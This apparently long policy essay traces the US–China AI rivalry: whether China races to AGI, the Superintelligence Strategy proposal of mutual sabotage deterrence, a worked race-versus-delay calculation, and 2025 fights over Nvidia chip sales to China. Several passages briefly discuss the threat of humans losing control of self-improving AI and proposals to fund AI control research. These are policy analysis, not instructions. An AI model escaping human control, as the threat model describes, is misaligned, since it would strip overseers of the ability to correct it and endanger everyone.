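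In early 2025 ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate between a believer and a skeptic over whether China was racing to AGI, and concluded that the skeptic had the better case, especially about the government. The believer could point to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, which called in April 2023 for developing "tongyong rengong zhineng", the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the phrase also means general-purpose AI, and a newspaper article explaining the meeting used it in that sense. The industry ministry funded "AGI" projects that called for data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but scattered them among many small clusters, some of which stood half idle. The Bank of China promised about $28 billion a year for AI, spread across fields from robots to new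 materials, while Stargate, an American data center venture, planned to spend $100 billion a year.

Some Chinese company founders did want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's ultimate goal. But their companies had much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

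Later government plans also stressed adoption. The "AI+" plan of August 2025, Beijing's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI. It aims to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei (2026), *Inside China's mind on AI*. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, told a panel in Davos that the omission reflected the government's emphasis, not a failure to see why AGI matters (transcript in Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*). The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced AI will transform the economy but are not organised around reaching human-level machines.

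Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite. Its evidence includes a state-backed institute for general AI that opened in 2020, city programs in Beijing and Shanghai, and Xi's April 2025 instruction to the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Some of this evidence is weak, because the paper treats the AI+ plan as a step towards AGI although the plan never uses the term, and two of the paper's examples are provincial competitions for AI applications. But it is right that adoption does not exclude frontier research, since widely used products bring in money and data that help developers build better models.

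Later events gave some support to the view that China is pursuing frontier AI. After Kimi K3 came out in 2026, a commentary in The Wire China argued that Beijing's interest in deployment did not mean Chinese labs had neglected the frontier. By November 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That month the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

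The claim that China was racing to AGI in 2024 was wrong about the government and partly right about a few companies that had big ambitions but small budgets. Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would try harder later has been more accurate, at least for the companies, though there is no public evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

The claim that China is racing to superintelligence may also be self-fulfilling. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people tied to the United States created and promoted almost all of this story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the related argument that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. If so, an American company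 that slows down loses ground first to other American companies, and China is partly an argument they use to persuade the government not to make them all slow down together.

### Should the United States go as fast as it can?

The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in military procurement, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. Kuiken compared the plan with the Apollo program, in which the government also paid companies to reach a national goal. When Axios asked about people losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability". Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way, but this answer is about who should own AGI and does not address what happens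 if the owner cannot control it.

Aschenbrenner took that danger more seriously. He thought the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from improving AI to making it safe. A two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He therefore wanted the United States to move quickly at first so that it could slow down later. He rejected a safety treaty between equals because either side could win permanently by cheating for a few months. Instead, he wanted the United States to offer China a deal once an American victory was clearly coming. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Dario Amodei proposed something similar in a 2024 essay, in which a group of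 democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and then offer access to the benefits as a reward for political reform.

This plan has the same weakness as the chip controls, whose defenders also said a lead would provide time. Somebody in power has to decide to slow down and use that time, and a government that has raced for years out of fear of China will find reasons to keep going. Aschenbrenner also expected leaps in AI and trillion-dollar data centers to make Beijing take AGI seriously. Going fast would therefore help bring about the Chinese effort he wanted to beat, though he thought the United States should plan for that effort anyway.

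Scharre preferred to call this kind of rivalry a "security dilemma", in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research, or 0.7 percent of its budget, too little to drive that kind of growth. Since then private companies have spent far more on AI than any army has. Scharre didn't count such money as arms spending, but Aschenbrenner would, because he thinks whoever has the strongest commercial model will have the strongest army.

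Earlier programs have taken less care when they were rushed. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious than they should have been. The paper advises a future government project to spend heavily on finding out how far China has really got. Kuiken's rule of always expecting to be surprised would make it more likely that the project misjudged a rival's progress in the same way.

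The fourth step also leaves out the option of widening a country's lead by slowing its rival instead of speeding up. After DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, several analysts called for tighter export controls for this reason. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful for the same reason.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, was another reply. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about catastrophic risks. Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepared training data and worked for the Pentagon. He had marked Trump's inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War".

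In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of the case for racing. They think superintelligence might give one country a "strategic monopoly", or complete dominance over all others. The quickest way to build it, they argue, would be to let AI do AI research on its own. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if that made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. But they think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed attempt, because current safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages safely.

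They fear that officials would try it anyway. Leaders afraid of China might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, just as some people during the Cold War said "better dead than Red". A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when he put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject three existing strategies. They argue that leaving AI unregulated would arm terrorists, and that a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They also argue that a government project like the one the commission proposed would provoke China, which could see the site by satellite and would act before it knew whether the Americans had won the race or lost control of the AI. The project they describe is a desert compound built to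 achieve global dominance, which goes beyond what the commissioners asked for. Their objection still applies to the milder plan, because the commissioners also wanted the government to race openly, and China could see company data centers just as easily.

The first part of their own strategy is deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The reasoning goes as follows:

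1. If one country races for superintelligence and loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project whichever way it would turn out.
3. They can do so fairly cheaply, because spies, hackers and missiles can all reach a data center.
4. Every government can foresee this, so none tries for a monopoly.

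The threats would escalate in steps. A government would start by spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs or make its chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think hacking would normally be enough. Burying data centers would not solve the problem, since it would make construction take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage the work.

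They believe this standoff already exists but that governments need to maintain it. They want governments to tell each other what would trigger each step, build large data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want governments to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. AI systems might one day inspect sites by reading a rival's code and reporting only whether it breaks the rules. The standoff would delay superintelligence while governments worked out safer ways to build it.

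The second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, who are harder to deter than governments. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences and would report every resale, so officials could track each chip. Inspectors would visit data centres, and software in the chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut them down if they were smuggled abroad. These rules go further than the 2022 controls by following chips after the sale. Companies would also guard model weights against theft and block dangerous requests.

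The third part, competitiveness, most resembles the NSCAI's thinking. It calls for the United States to make its own AI chips, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and to build drones, welcome foreign AI scientists and write laws for AI agents.

In 2021 Schmidt's commission wanted a lead of at least two generations in chips. Four years later he argued that pursuing a decisive lead could itself start a war. He had come to fear that China would see an all-out American effort to build superintelligence as an attack. His position had changed less than it appears, since he still wanted to compete hard on chips and weapons and had never proposed cutting off trade with China.

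### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

The nuclear comparison has weak points. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A government that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before the project succeeds, relying on secret intelligence about software that improves gradually. It could act too late to stop the project, or so early that it attacks an ordinary business. Kuiken thought the intelligence agencies might miss Chinese progress altogether. Inspections would help, but they require some trust, and governments would resort to sabotage because they lack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also call AI inspectors speculative.

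Aschenbrenner had already considered attacks on data centers and reached a gloomier conclusion. In a footnote he predicted a short period in which each side would have "tremendous" incentives to strike first and disable its rival's computers before the rival pulled permanently ahead. He also saw a real chance that this would happen during a world war, and noted that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the same vulnerability to keep the situation stable. Their version requires both sides to understand the threat in advance and believe it, whereas in Aschenbrenner's they discover it in the middle of a crisis.

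The standoff works "by default" only if Beijing fears an American superintelligence enough to sabotage it. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that Chinese leaders were focused on industrial uses of AI. If Washington had raced then, deterrence might not have stopped it, because Beijing had not recognized the danger. American officials could explain the danger to Beijing, but Beijing might then decide to build its own superintelligence.

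Sabotage might also only delay a project. The three cite Stuxnet, but Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. China is much stronger than Iran, with more data centers and more ways to retaliate. But their warning about a government project does not depend on MAIM working perfectly. Even a modest chance that China would attack is a drawback the commissioners did not mention.

### A worked example

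Simple arithmetic shows where racers and their critics part. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A government can race to AGI or delay for safety work. Delay is worthwhile when:

(drop in accident risk × cost of an accident) > (rise in the chance of being overtaken × cost of being overtaken)

Suppose that delay cuts the risk of a catastrophic accident from 10 to 7 percent but raises the chance that a rival reaches AGI first from 5 to 15 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is the better choice, because delay lowers the first risk by 3 percentage points and raises the second by 10. Delay is better only if an accident is more than about 3.3 times as bad as being overtaken.

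The rival might also have a catastrophic accident, which would hurt everyone. If it has a 20 percent chance of one after overtaking, the expected loss from being overtaken is 1 + (0.20 × 5) = 2. The extra ten points of risk of being overtaken then add 0.20 to the expected loss, and racing again has the lower total.

| Assumptions | Gain from delay | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
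| An accident is as bad as being overtaken | 0.03 | 0.10 | Race |
| An accident is five times worse | 0.15 | 0.10 | Delay |
| Also, a rival that overtakes has a 20% accident risk | 0.15 | 0.20 | Race |
| Also, the lead is long, so delay adds only 2 points to the chance of being overtaken | 0.15 | 0.04 | Delay |
| Short lead again, but American delay halves the rival's accident risk to 10% | 0.15 | 0.125 | Delay, narrowly |

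The last two rows reflect arguments already made. A long lead lets the United States be cautious with little risk of falling behind, which is Aschenbrenner's point. If the rival is hurrying partly because the United States is, delay makes both countries safer, as people who worry about a security dilemma would expect. In the example, someone who wants to race because China might be careless can agree with a critic, who worries that fear will make China hurry, on how bad an accident would be and still choose differently. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and small changes in them reverse the answer.

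The formula also assumes that any delay is unilateral. An agreement to slow down together could reduce the accident risk without raising the chance of being overtaken, if each side could verify that the other was complying.

### Sullivan's warning

Three days before he left office in January 2025, Sullivan warned of both catastrophe and a Chinese victory in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He said failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and could put extremely lethal weapons in many more hands, destroy jobs and spread misinformation. Private companies had built AI outside the government's control, unlike the atomic bomb, and Sullivan thought the government would need a new kind of relationship with them. He left open whether that meant regulation, support or "something more ambitious".

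He said that he was "not an AI doomer" and that the country could seize the benefits of AI if it was realistic about the dangers. He also wanted Trump to try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as earlier governments had done for nuclear weapons. The commissioners' proposal for an AGI program did not include such talks.

Other senior Biden officials, speaking anonymously to Axios, sounded more like the commissioners. They mentioned ethics, jobs and misinformation, but Axios had the impression that keeping China from winning mattered most to them. Their account is hard to reconcile with the tests for biological and nuclear dangers that the administration had ordered three months earlier, though officials may have talked most about the fear that was easiest to explain.

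Sullivan also described a conversation with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump's transition team and had called his meetings with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying". Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should care not only about dangers but also about whether the rest of the world ran its AI on American technology. Sullivan thought this was "a very fair point".

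## 2025: the second Trump administration and the split over selling chips to China

Andreessen had told Sullivan that Washington should care whether the rest of the world ran its AI on American technology. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made that their main measure of success. Sacks ran White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency, and Krishnan worked alongside him. By December Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-best chip. The China-competition camp split over such sales, and many of its veterans sided with people who feared AI itself.

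The catastrophic-risk camp badly needed allies by then, because it had lost most of the rules and many of the officials it had gained under Biden.

### Repeal, Paris and a new name

When Trump repealed Biden's 2023 order, developers of the largest models no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security or test results. This reporting requirement was the camp's only binding rule for AI developers. Trump's advisers objected mostly to the regulation that might have followed it, writing in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". OpenAI and Anthropic had separately agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their models, so testing could continue, but federal law no longer required a company to report a dangerous ability it found in its own model.

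On February 11 Vice President Vance spoke in Paris at the latest of the AI summits that had begun at Bletchley Park. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported, and argued that strict rules would unfairly protect established companies. He also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges quotes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). The speech changed no rules, but Washington had used earlier summits to urge other governments to test dangerous models, and the camp that favored such testing could no longer count on American support there.

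The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI kept testing models. Its job was now to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems and to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

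Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, responded favorably in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, calling the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". That was largely right about misuse but less so about loss of control. Biden's memorandum had also asked the institute to check whether models could act maliciously on their own. Nobody had demonstrated a catastrophe of that kind, so a center that concentrated on demonstrable risks had little reason to look for one. The House Science Committee (2026) named the same three dangers as Lutnick when it listed CAISI's tasks the following January.

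### The officials who left

On January 22, 2025, the White House told 160 career staff on loan to the National Security Council to clear their desks. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, wanted people committed to Trump's agenda. Trump had kept about 50 of Obama's officials in 2017, Curlee (2026) recalls in *The Purge*. Curlee was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programs until April 2, the day Trump met Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who brought research on staff members she considered disloyal.

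The White House fired several more officials over the next two days, Lee, Madhani and Miller reported in *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (2025). One was David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology. The NSA's director also lost his job. Trump removed Waltz on May 1 and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio the acting national security adviser. Later that month Trump and Rubio set out to halve the council's staff of 350, according to Axios' *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* (2025). Officials told Axios that layers of committees had slowed decisions. By June, Curlee writes, the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts, down from 186 at the end of Biden's term.

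Dean Ball, who was then writing the AI Action Plan at the White House science office, gives a friendlier account in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Ball took over almost all the AI work that the NSC had been handling, and thought the science office, with 25 or 30 people, achieved more than its much larger predecessor under Biden. But Ball says the office lost some influence over the departments, because cabinet secretaries could more easily resist White House staff who didn't have the NSC behind them. On chip controls, the attitude was "That's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it."

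Curlee was fired and Ball gained work from the cuts to the National Security Council (NSC), but they agree that it no longer coordinated policy as it had. In 2023, when the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell China a chip close to a banned one, the White House and three other agencies refused. By mid-2025 the NSC had few people left to organise such a refusal, and Commerce, whose job includes promoting American exports, had more room to decide for itself.

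The firings were a test of loyalty to Trump and did not favour either camp. The catastrophic-risk camp lost the office where Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan had worked and where officials could weigh biological dangers against commercial interests. The China-competition camp lost as much. Feith was a China hawk from Trump's first administration, and according to Lee and colleagues, Loomer thought Waltz relied too heavily on hawkish neoconservatives.

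The cuts left the White House with almost no staff in biosecurity, the field in which the catastrophic-risk camp had its roots. Congress had created a White House pandemic office in 2022, and it grew to more than 20 experts under Biden. Trump's team inherited six, and all of them had left by the end of June, a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health. Gerald Parker, who ran biosecurity at the NSC, resigned in July. For a time, no senior White House official was responsible for biological threats. The administration later appointed a director of the pandemic office, and KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Sara Brenner in the job. But a former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". If CAISI found that a model helped people make pathogens, the White House had few specialists left to decide how to respond.

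On August 19 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing the group of leaking secrets and of "politicizing and manipulating intelligence". They included Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, whose firing worried Buchanan. Barnes and Haberman reported that Nguyen and at least two other serving officials who lost their jobs had reputations for nonpartisan work. WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025) reported that the NSA's acting director, Lieutenant General William Hartman, pleaded with Gabbard on Nguyen's behalf and failed. Biden had chosen the NSA to run classified tests of models' hacking skills, so the catastrophic-risk camp lost a well-placed technical expert, as did those who wanted American spies to use AI before China's did.

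### What survived in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23 under the slogan "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, signed it with Sacks and Rubio. The plan gave federal agencies more than 100 directives, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), most of them about deregulation, data centers and adoption. It also kept much of the catastrophic-risk agenda.

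| Measure under Biden | What the July 2025 plan did with it |
|---|---|
| Developers must report training plans and test results | Left it out; relied on partnership with developers |
| Testing for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers | Kept it, led by CAISI, and added explosives |
| Testing whether models can act maliciously on their own | Left it out for American models; funded research on controlling AI |
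| Screening of DNA orders | Kept it and asked for real enforcement |
| Protection of AI companies from theft | Kept it, and asked for data centers that could resist hostile states |
| Dialogue with China about AI risks | Replaced it with efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies |

Trump's advisers justified several of these items on competitive grounds. Because the United States led in AI, they wrote, the dangers in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. They admitted that experts often could not explain why a model produced a particular output, and they wanted DARPA to lead a program on understanding and controlling AI because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. The NSCAI had made the same argument in 2021. An official could support all of this without worrying that AI might escape human control.

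The plan's biosecurity passage, by contrast, barely mentions rivals. The plan warned that AI could help "malicious actors" make harmful pathogens. Biden's framework had relied partly on DNA companies' word that they screened their orders. The new plan called for a way to enforce screening and for companies to share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one seller could not just buy from another. This was stronger than Biden's policy on paper, but agencies still had to carry out the plan's recommendations, and Parker resigned the same month.

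The plan also promoted open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. Trump's advisers valued these models partly because they could become the standard the rest of the world builds on. They left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

### The diffusion rule and the first reversal on chips

In the plan, Trump's advisers said that denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security. They proposed location checks built into chips to catch smuggling, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. They also threatened tariffs on allies that filled the gap in China's supply. Yet nine days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would resume selling one of its AI chips to China.

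The Trump administration dropped the export limits it had inherited for most countries other than China. A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department had issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy none. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, faced caps of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, unless the buyers met strict security conditions. The rule also restricted the export of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to get computing power they could not buy at home. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese companies were doing this by training models in Malaysia or Singapore.

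The rule would also have kept the largest clusters and the strongest models in a few trusted places, which mattered to people who worried about AI itself. But anyone who measured success by market share had little reason to limit sales to friendly countries, which might turn to Huawei instead. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It later let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and said these sales would promote "continued American AI dominance".

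The administration at first tightened controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay just within the earlier limits. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) attributes the requirement to fear that Chinese supercomputers would use the chips. Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. The decision was a victory for people who wanted to deny China computing power. It came less than two weeks after Trump had fired Feith, so the purge alone does not explain what happened next.

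On July 14 Nvidia announced that it had applied to resume selling the H20 and that the government had promised it licences. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump in person. Lutnick described the sales as part of a deal in which China would resume exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, gave another reason. He said that if China stopped buying American chips, it would make its own and might "jump ahead", according to Li (2025) in *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips*.

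These explanations conflict. If selling the chips was good for America anyway, the United States gave up nothing to get minerals. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubts that the chips were a concession, saying that Beijing never asked for the H20 and even thanked Washington for releasing it unprompted. Axios reported that by September the government planned to take 15 percent of the revenue from such sales, which suggests that money mattered too.

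### The case for selling

Sacks, Krishnan, Lutnick, Hassett and Huang each stressed a different part of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The country whose technology the rest of the world uses will set the standards and earn the most money for the next round of research.
2. If China cannot buy American chips, its developers will buy Huawei's, and Huawei will get better and start to sell abroad.
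3. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it hard for them to leave.
4. The United States should therefore sell China chips good enough to keep it buying, and save the best ones for itself.

Lutnick summed up the third step on television by saying that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Khan and Flynn had also wanted China to stay dependent on foreign chips, but they wanted Washington to be able to refuse particular buyers, whereas Sacks's side mainly wanted the customers.

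Opponents of the sales mostly accepted that the United States should spread its technology around the world. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called this "completely the right approach" at a briefing recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. But McGuire defined it as American chips in American clouds running American models, not in Chinese data centers running Chinese models. Doshi compared selling only the chips to spreading enriched uranium so that the nuclear age would run on American fuel. Doshi admitted that AI is not a nuclear weapon, but argued that a buyer's dependence on an input is worth little if the buyer uses it to compete with you in everything else.

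The second and third steps depend on Beijing's cooperation, and there is some evidence that Beijing won't cooperate. Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese officials, reminding them of the opium that Britain once forced on China. They told companies not to order the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Michael Horowitz, another participant in the briefing, said that attempts to drive out Chinese producers by selling into their market had failed in every other industry for 20 or 30 years. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argued that developers could move from one kind of chip to another within months. He noted that developers had reportedly trained the two best models of late 2025 on chips from Google and Amazon. But the companies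 behind those models have some of the world's best engineers, and smaller Chinese developers would probably find it harder to switch.

China's ban also weakens the case against selling, because approving sales does little harm if Beijing keeps Nvidia out. Supporters of sales were right that Huawei benefits when Nvidia can't compete with it, but their strategy depended on Beijing letting Chinese companies choose Nvidia, and it was unwilling.

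### The case for denying

Republican and Democratic lawmakers objected within days. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese companies were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). On July 28 Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, and four other senior Democrats expressed "grave concern" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The same day two House Democrats condemned the use of export controls as leverage in trade talks with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Export Controls Should Not Be Bargaining Chips in China Trade Talks*, 2025).

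The fullest statement of the case came in a third letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), which 20 former officials, researchers and investors sent on July 28. The signatories had served presidents of both parties and included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Obama (Nextgov, *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*, 2025). Feith also signed, less than four months after Trump had fired him.

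The letter's first argument was that the H20 outperformed the H100, a chip the Trump administration still banned, at running finished models, which is called inference. Export rules mainly limited a chip's raw calculating power, which matters most for training a model. Inference often depends more on how quickly the chip can read from memory, and Nvidia had given the H20 fast memory. Inference performance mattered more in 2025 than it had in 2022 because the newest models improved their answers through long chains of reasoning, which take a lot of inference.

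They also argued that every chip sold to China was one fewer for American companies, since the H20 needed many of the same factories and components as Nvidia's newest chips, which were sold out. This argument is strong only while chips are scarce. It also undercuts the claim that selling to China brings in extra money for research because, as Doshi pointed out, Nvidia gained little from those sales if American customers would buy every chip it could make.

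The signatories fully expected China's army to use the chips, because of Beijing's military-civil fusion policy. Huang, like Dean Ball, thought the army would get the chips it needed regardless, and added that it would not trust American chips with sensitive work. Alperovitch answered that Chinese agencies cannot put classified data on rented servers in Malaysia, so chips inside China have a military value that rented chips abroad do not. His argument seems right, though nobody knows how much difference it would make.

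Phenomenal World objected to the whole policy of denial, citing DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model alarmed Washington in January 2025. It argued that the controls were pointless if DeepSeek had done without the banned chips, and had failed if DeepSeek had obtained them. But controls can make AI development slower and more expensive without preventing it. After DeepSeek's success, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, according to the July 28 letter. They are unlikely to have spent so much on American chips if they could manage without them.

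### Hawks, safety advocates and "doomers"

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* presented the signatories as a coalition. The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official, signed first. Other signatories included technology policy researchers, well-known China hawks from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Hudson Institute, and Oren Cass, who wants the Republican Party to put workers ahead of business. People who fear AI itself could support chip limits for Aschenbrenner's reason, to gain time for caution. But the letter doesn't mention loss of control or engineered pathogens, and the safety advocates who signed it endorsed an argument made entirely on the hawks' terms.

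That made sense as a tactic, because in 2025 an official who raised the danger of losing control of AI risked being dismissed as an alarmist, while nobody in Washington could easily dismiss the danger of arming China. The drawback was that the hawks had promised nothing in return. Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to support testing American models, and some signers probably opposed such testing.

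The alliance's main project in Congress was the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Banks called it an "America First amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast. The proposal didn't ban sales to China, and Alperovitch thought no one could reasonably object to giving American customers priority. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which stood to benefit as chip buyers, supported it, according to ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China*.

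Nvidia, which could make as much as $50 billion a year from AI chips in China, responded with an aggressive lobbying campaign. It described the proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers", though a conservative Republican had written it. Huang also called China hawks unpatriotic. The Republicans who supported the amendment were shocked. When Alperovitch attacked the chip sales, he felt obliged to say, "I'm not an 'AI doomer'".

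Nvidia's label had some basis, since people who fear AI disasters did support chip limits and one of their organisations had published the July letter. But Pottinger and Feith had wanted to restrict Chinese technology since Trump's first term, when hardly anyone in government talked about superintelligence, and Banks's amendment did not mention AI safety. A dispute among people who wanted to beat China was awkward for a company that wanted to sell there, and the label recast it as one between believers in technology and pessimists.

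In October the Senate passed a defence bill that included the amendment. Congress left it out of the final version in December. Alperovitch credited Huang with defeating it, but at the time still hoped Congress would revive the idea.

### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would take a 25 percent cut. Hours earlier, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced an operation that stopped smugglers from selling $160 million in Nvidia chips, including H200s.

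The H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, and Trump withheld the newer Blackwell chips. According to McGuire, the H200 was six times better than the best chip China could then obtain, and nine times above the limit in the export rules. Huawei's published plans included no comparable chip until 2028, and its 2026 chip would be worse than its 2025 one. The approval also undermined a US ban, in place since December 2024, on selling China the fast memory that AI chips need, because every H200 contains it.

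A fee of 25 percent doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. McGuire saw it as a sign that officials, who had once judged such sales by their effect on national security, now treated them as business deals. The fee also gives the government a reason to want more sales. If Nvidia sold $50 billion worth of chips, the Treasury would receive $12.5 billion.

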